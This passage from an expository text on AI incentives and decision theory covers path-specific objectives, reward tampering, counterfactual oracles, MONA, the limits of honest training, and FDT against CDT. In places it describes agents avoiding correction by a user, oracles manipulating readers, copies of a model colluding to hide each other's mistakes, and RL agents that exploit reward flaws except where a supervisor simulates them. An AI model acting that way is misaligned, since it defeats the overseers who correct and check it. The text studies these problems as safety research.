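*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned the redesign into a general method. It calls part of the environment delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. It may be unethical for a company to decide which beliefs its software should encourage, so Farquhar et al. would rather give the software no incentive to influence them at all.

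Let *a* be the act we want to score, ā a default act, and Z the delicate variables. The path-specific objective gives *a* the score

U_{a, Z_ā}

This is the utility if the system did *a* but Z took the values it would have had under ā. We used the same kind of nested counterfactual to test for an instrumental control incentive, and here training maximises it. If *a* is showing polarising posts, ā is showing neutral posts and Z is the user's opinion, then polarising posts score 0.3 and neutral posts score 0.5. Strictly, the objective is the difference from the default act, which is −0.2 for polarising posts and 0 for neutral ones, but this does not change the ranking. If the system will act again later, the designers also have to assume a policy for its later acts.

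The designers need to estimate Z_ā. The most principled way is to simulate how Z would develop under a policy they trust. If they can't do that, they can use a rule for how Z tends to change without interference, or freeze Z at its present value, as in the predicted-clicks recommender.

Farquhar and colleagues first tried their method in a toy environment where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path would earn 10, but it is blocked by a person, whom the agent can barge into a river. The person's position is the delicate variable. When the objective freezes it at "on the path", the short path counts as blocked whatever the agent does, so the long path is best. To compare the agents, they also calculated what each would earn if barging carried a penalty of 11, assuming that the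 designers did not know how to specify this penalty.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random act at each step | takes the short path only if it has barged by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last agent still responds to where the person is, but it never puts the person in the river to get the ice cream. It also would not help the person out of the river, because the objective removes any reason to change the person's position.

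The second experiment used a simulated recommender that David Krueger and colleagues had built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more loyal to the service when they clicked and more interested in any topic they saw. A training procedure repeatedly replaced the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful, which favoured those that made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They scored each recommender as if interests had developed without its influence.

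All three ways of estimating Z_ā reduced the drift in users' interests over 2,000 steps without meaningfully reducing accuracy. They increased training time by less than 15% and left the change in loyalty about the same. These results come from a small simulation, where the experimenters could compute the counterfactual directly. With real users, no experiment can measure a path-specific effect over several steps without further assumptions.

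### No incentive, but still an effect

In the simulation, users' interests still drifted under the new objective. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more drift, because they showed each user the same topics more often.

The redesign can change nothing in our own example too. If moderate users clicked on polarising posts at a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.3, these posts would get more clicks than neutral ones even with opinions held at moderate. The redesigned recommender would then show them to everyone, and everyone's opinion would harden, as under the old objective.

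Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if influence that serves no purpose is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if this is true of it, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but would survive being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences in many directions. But they also consider that the content a user finds most interesting might happen to be content that would radicalise them. Nobody has a general way to prove that a variable is stable, though a single example can show that it isn't.

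Penalising any change in opinion would discourage side effects, but it would also give the system an incentive to keep opinions as they are, perhaps by hiding news that would give users a good reason to change their minds. A path-specific objective makes the system indifferent to such changes, which is better only if most of its side effects are harmless.

### Tampering with the reward function

An agent may also be able to influence the program that calculates its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this problem for agents that learn to maximise a total reward over time. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, and Θ_t the reward function in force at that time. A standard agent at time k maximises

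Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over later times t

The agent's acts can affect Θ_t, so it can gain by changing the reward function instead of the world. Current-reward-function optimisation, which the authors trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, replaces this sum with

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

The agent now scores every future state with the reward function it has at the time of the decision. It cannot affect that function, because Θ_k is already in place when it acts.

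In the authors' example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but by mistake the reward function starts out giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user standing nearby corrects the function if the agent passes. The agent can also reverse either sign itself by standing on certain squares. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond:

| In the goal area | Initial function | Both signs positive | Corrected function |
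|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything | 1 | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent makes both signs positive and collects everything, for a reward of 3. That outcome is worth only 1 under the initial reward function, so an agent that uses its current function does better by leaving the signs alone and collecting the rocks.

But this agent may still resist correction. If it takes into account that it would collect the diamond after meeting the user, it values the meeting at −1, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the same problem for human overrides. If people's power to enforce a decision could prevent an agent from reaching its goal, the agent has an incentive to modify that power.

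Everitt and colleagues therefore consider an agent that plans as if its current reward function will govern everything it does later. It expects to collect two rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The user then corrects the function, and the agent collects the diamond. The agent accepts correction because its plan rests on a false assumption about what it will do afterwards. A designer who worries more about accidental changes to the reward function than about the agent blocking the user's corrections might still prefer the agent that protects its reward function.

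Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, for example, an agent might gain by changing it to look more cooperative. Rewards must also depend only on the state of the world, not on later changes to the reward function.

Another option is to use the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed some safe policy, such as going straight to the user and staying there. The agent can then predict that the user would have made diamonds valuable, and it collects the diamond. It can plan for corrections but gains nothing by preventing them. However, it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made if the agent had followed the safe policy.

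Protecting the reward function does not protect its inputs. In another version of the example, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its own camera. The main proposed remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, because an agent that knows the pictures are fake does not believe it has collected any diamonds. The reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly.

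### Oracles that earn nothing when people read the answer

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions, but its answers can still change the world. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a trusted oracle that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. Investors then pull out, the company goes bankrupt, and the oracle receives the maximum score for accuracy.

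Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, whose reward depends on its answer only when nobody reads it:

1. The oracle gives an answer *o* to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. Occasionally, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone. The authors call this event an erasure, E.
3. After an erasure, the system waits until F is known and rewards the oracle for accuracy, for instance with −(F − o)².
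4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

The best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure, E(F | E). Suppose erasures happen 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases, every answer earns zero, including one that manipulates its readers. In the 1%, nobody reads the answer, so it can't manipulate anyone, and the reward depends only on accuracy.

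A small neural network was trained in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would make 6 if nobody read the prediction would therefore make 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. An ordinary oracle could be exactly right by predicting 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but not for those that people read.

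*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer. It argues for answers that are still correct after people have read them. But a question may have several such answers, and an oracle that chooses among them influences what happens. For example, if it gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, depositors may stay calm and 5% may be right, but if it says 90%, they may panic and make 90% right.

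The objection is more serious for some questions than for others. Someone who wants to know what profit to expect needs the figure of 7.8. But someone who asks about future dangers wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on a warning, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that we would like making such a prediction to stop it from coming true. The paper also moves the erasures into the oracle's planning model, so nobody has to hide real answers.

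*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adopts a similar idea for a proposed system called Scientist AI. Users would ask it how likely an event is, assuming its answer has no effect. The paper warns that if a hypothetical contradicts the system's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could seem valid. It also suggests using a second copy of the system to check whether showing people the answer would do harm.

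People can ask a counterfactual oracle only questions whose answers someone can check after an erasure. The question "will this treatment work?" is useful only if doctors try the treatment even when nobody has read the answer. People also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

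Users could instead ask the predictor what would happen after each action they might take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a predictor can then influence their choice by misreporting some of its predictions. If it makes an action look bad enough, nobody takes that action, so nobody finds out that the prediction was false.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Some kinds of influence benefit a system only after a delay, so designers can also remove the gain by shortening the period over which they reward the system. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that can use early rounds of a conversation to build up influence over a person and exploit it later. With one choice of settings, the adviser does best by never building up influence in sessions of up to 15 rounds, but building it up becomes worthwhile at 16. The threshold depends on how quickly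 influence grows, which designers may not know for real users.

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", shortens the period to a single step. The agent's reward for each act is the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the act improves future prospects. Later events don't affect this reward, so the agent has nothing to gain from a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand. In the example with cats and pandas, the first panda post would earn 0.4 and a cat post 0.5, so the agent would choose the cat post unless the overseer approved of getting users interested in pandas. The agent can still exploit mistakes in the reward for a single act, but *MONA* describes this problem as easier to deal with.

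### When correct feedback is not enough

So far we have assumed that a trained system pursues the objective its designers reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from June 2026, shows that even perfectly accurate rewards during training do not guarantee this. It uses causal influence diagrams to model a system that answers questions, some about facts its developers cannot observe. For example, the system might judge whether a piece of code is correct. A human evaluator also judges the code, and the system gets a reward if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess.

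The paper calls an answer honest if the system itself considers it the most probable. A system could instead learn to give whatever answer the evaluator would give, and the paper calls such a system an evaluation simulator. Suppose the evaluator and the system both correctly judge all 10,000 pieces of code in training. An honest system and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers and earn the same reward. If they later see code with a bug too subtle for the evaluator to find, the honest system reports that the code is faulty, while the evaluation simulator reports that it is correct.

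The main theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. According to the theorem, the developers' training strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system if it does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, copying them is rewarded more than honesty, so every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

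Most of the paper's assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. Under these assumptions, the system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, every question clearly refers to one of those variables, and the system is never wrong about what it observes. The result about predictable mistakes also requires that the answer affect nothing except the reward, which excludes self-fulfilling predictions.

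The theorem shows only that training of this kind cannot guarantee an honest system, not that honest systems are impossible or even unlikely. It does not apply if the evaluator would be right under all conditions, or if the developers can favour honest systems on the basis of something other than their behaviour. The paper suggests that interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal workings, could provide such feedback. The evaluator's mistakes are also less harmful when the system cannot predict them, because honesty may still receive the highest reward on average.

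The main theorem follows from a more general result that applies to any objective, including the redesigned ones. Suppose a company trains its recommender on predicted clicks, but only with users whose opinions no post can shift. For these users, neutral posts score 0.5 and polarising posts score 0.3 on both real and predicted clicks. Training could therefore produce either a recommender that maximises predicted clicks or one that maximises real clicks. A recommender that maximises real clicks will start showing polarising posts as soon as it serves suggestible users.

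## Choosing an act, a policy or an algorithm

The redesigned objectives break paths that start at a system's decision, so they work only if we identify that decision correctly. So far we have treated the decision as a single act, such as showing a post, and CDT usually does the same.

But before a system acts, other people and programs can respond to how it makes decisions. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) expect AI systems to face such situations more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect a system's code or weights. An agent in this position could imagine setting her act, her decision rule (the mapping from what she observes to what she does), or the output of an algorithm that other machines also run. Her choice may depend on which she imagines setting, even if her beliefs and goals stay the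 same.

### Adding the decision rule to the graph

A mechanised causal graph gives every variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of a coin toss is the coin's bias, and the mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Other variables can depend on a mechanism too. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the agent's rule and not on her act:

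- decision rule → prediction → payoff
- decision rule → act → payoff

The rule takes the place of the agent's "disposition" in the earlier graph of this problem. MacDermott and colleagues use it to compare EDT and CDT with a newer theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should look for the best output of the algorithm by which she decides, not for the best physical act. If D is the act, R the decision rule and U the payoff, the three theories maximise:

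- EDT: E[U | D = d, observations]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), observations]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

FDT also needs a special notion of intervention, but this makes no difference in Newcomb's problem.

EDT and CDT recommend the same choices as they did with the earlier graph. FDT's intervention changes the rule, and the prediction changes with it. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, the values are therefore the same as in EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

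FDT disagrees with EDT about the smoking lesion, however. The agent's decision rule has no effect on whether she has the lesion, so the probability of the lesion stays at 0.2 and smoking is better by 1, as in CDT. FDT also recommends graduate school to Nozick's would-be academic, because his decision rule did not determine who his father was. A one-boxer who sets the decision rule can therefore recommend smoking and graduate school without the tickle defence.

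Two-boxers may suspect that this is a form of backtracking. The predictor examined the agent's rule yesterday, so if she supposes today that the rule is different, she must suppose that it was different yesterday. The graph represents this change like any other intervention, but that does not show that she still has any control over the rule the predictor saw.

### When the agent can see the million

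EDT and FDT disagree about Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box if she saw it full. MacDermott and colleagues explain why the forecast has to be about her response to a full box. If it were just about her choice, a contrary agent could make every forecast wrong by taking both boxes when the second is full and only the second when it is empty.

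Suppose she sees the million. EDT and CDT both take this observation as given and, as we saw earlier, recommend taking both boxes. FDT compares decision rules without conditioning on what she sees. If she takes both boxes whenever the second is empty, a 99% predictor gives these results:

| Rule on seeing the million | Forecast right (0.99) | Forecast wrong (0.01) | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
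| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Take only the million | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |

MacDermott and colleagues give the same totals, but a footnote in their paper has $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000, which would make the smaller total $10,990.

FDT therefore recommends leaving a visible thousand dollars behind. Such a theory is called updateless, because the agent evaluates her decision rules without first updating on her observations. Choosing a rule is not enough, because an agent who chose a rule but still conditioned on seeing the million would treat the forecast as settled and take both boxes.

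Yudkowsky and Soares defend this recommendation with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce a promise to pay but can tell with 99% accuracy whether it is a lie. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an agent who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while one who wouldn't loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

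Once she is safely in the city, EDT and CDT both recommend keeping the $1,000. Many people think she should pay, yet the problem has the same structure as the transparent-box problem. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions about these cases depend too much on the story to provide much evidence. They also mention that the desert case has moral overtones, which seems important. Someone may think the agent should pay because she promised to, and that reason doesn't apply to leaving money in a box.

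### The twin in the other room

The rule's effect on the predictor was an ordinary physical one, since the predictor looked at the agent. With identical twins, this is no longer so. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider two deterministic agents with the same program, who play a Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms. One agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
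|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

If the twin cooperates with probability p, and the agent's act does not affect p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. CDT recommends defecting, so two CDT agents get 1 each. EDT recommends cooperating, because the agent's cooperation is conclusive evidence that the twin will cooperate.

To apply FDT, we have to decide what it means to set the decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues imagine that each machine compiles the same source code into a policy. A physical intervention changes the compiled policy on one machine only, so the twin doesn't change and defecting is still better by 1. A logical intervention, which is the kind FDT uses, changes what the source code compiles to on every machine. Both agents then change together, so cooperating gives a payoff of 2, compared with 1 for defecting.

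There are now two separate questions. One is whether the agent conditions on her act, intervenes on it physically or intervenes on it logically. The other is whether she updates on her observations before choosing. MacDermott and colleagues combine the answers into six theories:

| Theory | What the agent does | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | conditions on act and observations | one box | both | cooperate |
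| CDT | sets act physically, given observations | both | both | defect |
| Updateful FDT | sets act logically, given observations | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | conditions on rule | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | sets rule physically | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | sets rule logically | one box | one box | cooperate |

An updateless CDT agent can leave the visible thousand behind without using any unusual notion of causation. To cooperate with a twin, an agent must either use such a notion or rely on evidence, as in EDT.

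The theories also differ in how an agent could learn the probabilities she needs. An agent using EDT can watch similar agents and record what they do and what they get. An agent using CDT needs an experiment that assigns acts at random in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. The experiment for updateless CDT would assign decision rules instead, and the predictor could examine them. MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment, even in principle, that would reveal the effects of a logical intervention. They suggest that updateless EDT could stand in for FDT, because it needs only observed frequencies and seems to disagree with FDT only about problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

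### The case for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares compare twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both are adding 6288 and 1048, it makes no sense to imagine one displaying a different sum while the other stays the same. In their view, CDT makes a similar mistake when it holds the twin's act fixed, and EDT makes the opposite mistake by treating every correlation as if it mattered.

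They illustrate EDT's mistake with a letter about termites. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has an infestation, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these conditions holds:

- there are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter
- there are termites, and she will not pay on receiving it

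Given the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying, for a loss of $1,000 rather than $1,000,000. The tickle defence does not change this recommendation, because the correlation remains even if she knows her own mind perfectly. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If one house in ten has them, agents who would pay lose 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900 on average, and agents who would refuse lose $100,000. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

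One objection to causal decision theory (CDT) uses a story from Gibbard and Harper. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. Death has already recorded a perfect prediction of where he will be. If the man follows CDT and expects to stay, fleeing looks better, but once he expects to flee, staying looks better. Joyce's version of CDT lets him settle on a probability of 0.5005 that he will stay and that Death will be in Damascus. Both options then seem to be worth $499,500, although he knows he will die whichever he chooses.

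Yudkowsky and Soares now offer him a truly random coin for $1. If he lets the coin decide, Death cannot predict his choice, and his chance of survival rises from zero to a half. But he calculates that tossing the coin is also worth $499,500, so he does not buy it. An FDT agent would buy the coin.

CDT can recommend its own replacement. Suppose a program that follows CDT can rewrite itself shortly before someone copies it and has the copies play the twin's game. If it makes itself cooperative, each copy gets 2 instead of 1, so CDT recommends the change. If the opportunity comes after the copying, CDT recommends against it, because rewriting one copy does not cause the other to change. Soares and Fallenstein object that the program's goals are the same at both times. They add that a program that rewrote itself in this way could still be exploited by anyone who obtained its original code before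 the change. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that rational advice can change over time like this.

### What if an algorithm gave a different output?

An algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If FDT outputs "one box" for a certain input, that is as necessary as 6288 + 1048 = 7336. An agent who asks what would happen if it output "both boxes" for that input is supposing something impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts are of little help with counterpossibles, because the antecedent is true in no possible world.

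Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles FDT's "main drawback" relative to CDT. Their formula takes a graph of the logical dependences as given, and they have no general method for finding that graph. They are encouraged that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, but that is a rather different task. For all the mathematician knows, the conjecture may be false, whereas an FDT agent who has worked out her decision still has to say what would have followed from a different one.

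The gap matters most when two algorithms are similar but not identical. Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms as well as of logical counterfactuals. According to the blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, there is probably no answer to whether changing the algorithm of one version of the AI model Claude would change that of the next version.

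Exact copies are easier to analyze. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post considers twins who differ only in the color of their rooms, one red and one blue. If one twin cooperates, we can swap the words "red" and "blue" in a complete record of that twin's computation and get a valid record for the other, so the other twin cooperates too. The proof relies on a symmetry that two versions of an AI model do not have.

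Another approach is to do without counterfactuals and use proofs. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that knows its own program and has a program that represents its environment. It chooses as follows:

1. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, it looks for an act for which it can prove "if my program outputs this act, this outcome follows".
3. It takes the first such act it finds.

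The method can give wrong advice because, in standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose we use it to advise a program that always outputs "low", when "high", "medium" and "low" would earn 3, 2 and 1 respectively. We can prove that the program never outputs "medium". We can therefore prove that if it outputs "medium" it earns 3, so the method may pick "medium" as the best option.

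An agent that applies the method to itself avoids this problem. If it could prove that it would not take an act, it could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome. It would then take the act, contradicting the proof. So if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, no such proof exists. The agent avoids the problem because it cannot rule out any of its acts in advance, which is an odd basis for a theory of counterfactuals. The method also assumes that the agent can always tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do, and it does not handle uncertain outcomes.

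Proving what others will do can even put an agent at a disadvantage. In one game, a person and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing. A person who knows that the agent will predict her number can write 9, and the agent's best reply is then 1.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most agents do not need counterpossibles. People rarely know which algorithm they use. For them, "if my algorithm recommended one box" can mean "if I used an algorithm that recommends one box", which is an ordinary possibility. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks this reading still gives FDT's usual answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Damascus. It is less clear that it works in the twin case, because if one agent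 had used a different algorithm, her twin might have kept the old one.

The reading also fails for an agent who is certain which algorithm she uses, as an AI system that can read its own source code might be. For these agents, Kocurek suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what its words mean. We can reason consistently about such changes, but Kocurek concedes that context has to determine which ones are reasonable.

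### The causalist reply

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also raises the problem of counterpossibles, but he mainly objects to FDT's advice. Suppose someone will ruin you unless you pay $1, and would probably not have threatened you if you were the kind of person who refuses. You are certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT recommends refusing, which Schwarz thinks is absurd because you have already been threatened and can no longer avoid it.

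Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of result. In their example, a blackmailer demands $1,000 from an agent and threatens to release information that would cost her $1,000,000. The blackmailer makes the threat only after predicting that the agent will pay, but wrongly predicts this of 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. Agents who refuse therefore lose $900 on average, while those who pay lose $1,000. FDT recommends that an agent refuse even after she has received the threat and will lose the whole $1,000,000 by refusing.

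Whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents depends on which agents we compare. Among agents already facing the same threat, or the same two transparent boxes, those who follow CDT do better. FDT agents usually do better if we also count how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist will not count Newcomb's problem as fair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent cannot affect.

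FDT agents do not always do better on the broader comparison either. In Schwarz's example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would prefer a miserable existence to none. FDT therefore recommends having children. If he follows it, he has a worse life than a CDT agent in his position, although his own choice cannot affect whether he was born.

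Schwarz also points out that an agent with different goals can get some of FDT's advantages. If the twins care about each other's payoffs as much as their own, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 3 when the other cooperates, and cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2 when the other defects, so CDT recommends cooperating. An agent who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer will also refuse to pay. Schwarz's point is a good reply to someone designing a successful agent, but it does not show what a selfish twin should do.

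As for the calculators, Schwarz denies that CDT involves impossible suppositions. A causal theorist who asks what would happen if the agent took one box can imagine that the agent's decision process also leads to taking one box. She holds the contents of the box fixed but lets the output of the process vary. This works for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor can be wrong. With perfect twins who run the same program, supposing that only one of them cooperates means supposing that one machine malfunctions or that the programs differ. Both are possible, but the agent is certain that neither is true, so the difficulty is much like the one about deterministic laws.

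### Measuring a theory by its results

Sjölander tries to make "doing better" precise. He asks what people would earn on average if a policy-maker could set everyone's decision theory, for instance through education. In his model of Newcomb's problem, let x be the small prize and z the large one, and let P(CDT) and P(EDT) be the probabilities that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when everyone follows that theory. Average earnings are then:

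- under CDT: x + z × (1 − P(CDT))
- under EDT: z × (1 − P(EDT))

CDT therefore does better if the difference P(CDT) − P(EDT) is less than x/z. With the usual prizes, this ratio is $1,000/$1,000,000 = 0.001.

We cannot infer the size of the difference from the predictor's present accuracy. The predictor may be accurate only because age happens to correlate with the theory a person follows. If the policy-maker taught everyone CDT, the predictor's forecasts would then stay the same, and people would be $1,000 better off than under EDT. But if the predictor reads brain activity and remains 99% accurate under both theories, the difference is 0.98 and people would be $979,000 better off under EDT.

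This is a useful result about predictors, but the measure probably cannot settle which theory is right. It treats the decision theory as something that can be set before the prediction, and two-boxers say that an agent already facing the boxes cannot do this. A policy-maker who follows CDT would agree that people should learn EDT if the second predictor is coming, because teaching them EDT would cause it to fill more boxes. She could still consistently take both boxes when her own turn came.

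The measure also applies to only one problem at a time. Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if people's beliefs are correct and their theory affects their payoffs only through their acts, as in the smoking lesion. A policy-maker who had to choose a single theory for all problems would need to know how often people meet good predictors. Sjölander also assumes that theories which always recommend the same act lead to the same forecasts, so his comparison gives EDT and FDT equal scores in Newcomb's problem.

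### How incentives depend on what the agent sets

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that mechanised graphs could extend the analysis of incentives to agents with different decision theories, but they do not develop this extension. We can develop it for Newcomb's problem using the earlier criterion, which requires a directed path from the decision through a variable to a utility.

Suppose first that the decision is the act. The only arrow from the act leads to the payoff, so no path runs through the prediction, and the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it. She would still benefit from controlling it. If the predictor has a 99% chance of correctly predicting that she will take both boxes, her expected payoff is $11,000. If she could choose the prediction herself, she would get $1,001,000. The value of control is therefore $990,000, but her act can't influence the prediction, just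 as Mr Jones can't influence the weather.

Now let the decision be the rule, and treat the act as an ordinary variable that follows from it. The graph has the path

decision rule → prediction → payoff

and therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the prediction. To check that the incentive is present, we keep the optimal rule, which is to take one box, but give the prediction the value it would have had under the rule of taking both. The million is then there with probability 0.01, so expected winnings fall from $990,000 to $10,000. Nothing about the boxes or the predictor has changed between the two analyses.

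In the twin's game, we must also specify the kind of intervention. A path runs from the agent's rule to the twin's act only if she sets the rule logically rather than physically, and in that case the incentive is present. Her payoff from cooperating is 2, but it would be 0 if the twin acted as it would have if her rule were to defect.

This could matter for proposals to have AI systems police one another. Suppose a developer has two copies of a model check each other's work, and staying silent about the other's mistakes corresponds to cooperating in the twin's game. If each copy treats only its own act as open to choice, both report the mistakes they find. If each treats the shared algorithm as open to choice, both stay silent, and a developer relying on a diagram that starts from the individual act will not foresee this. MacDermott and colleagues raise the same worry about systems meant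 to keep each other honest.

The counterfactual oracle depends on a similar assumption. Its answer cannot influence the world during an erasure, because nobody reads it. But people did read the same algorithm's answers on other occasions, and those answers may have affected the quantity it now has to predict. If the oracle treats its algorithm as open, those effects lie on a path from its decision to its reward.

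When other agents are involved, we also have to say what they know about the intervention. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, distinguish interventions that agents learn about before choosing their policies from those they learn about too late. In one of their examples, a firm can see whether applicants went to university but not whether they are hard-working. Suppose hard workers are more likely to go, and a government then sends everyone to university. If the firm learns of this before fixing its hiring rule, it can stop treating a degree as a sign of hard work, but if it has already fixed the rule, it will go on doing so. Likewise, a Newcomb predictor can adjust its forecast if it sees a change to the agent's rule before filling the boxes, but it cannot respond to a later change in her act.

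An incentive analysis therefore has to specify whether the agent treats itself as choosing an act, a decision rule or an algorithm. This depends on how the agent makes decisions, which the environment's causal graph does not specify.

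## Whether trained systems follow the incentives in the diagram

How an AI system makes decisions depends on how its developers train it, and training does not always produce the optimal policies that incentive analysis assumes. A diagram predicts a trained system's behaviour only if:

1. The graph is right, including what it marks as the decision.
2. The system is close to optimal for the utility in the diagram.
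3. The system can pick up the effect in question, either from experience or from a model of its environment.

The recommender could fail the last condition. Suppose opinions harden only after ten polarising posts in a row. A recommender that occasionally tries a single polarising post gets a click rate of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for neutral posts, so it goes back to neutral posts and never reaches the higher click rate that follows once opinions harden. If one post is enough, however, a program that only counts clicks will learn that polarising posts get a click rate of 0.8, and it will gain from hardening opinions without representing them.

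### Learning to ignore an override

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which acts bring the most reward. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied what happens when something, such as a supervisor, can override the act the program selects. They found that common learning algorithms respond differently to the same supervisor.

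In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or for real, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other place. In both places it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In the simulation, proper work earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. For real, proper work earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. But before any real attempt, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent gets −3.

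| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | real | works properly | exploits | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. An agent that always worked properly and chose the real task would average 1.8.

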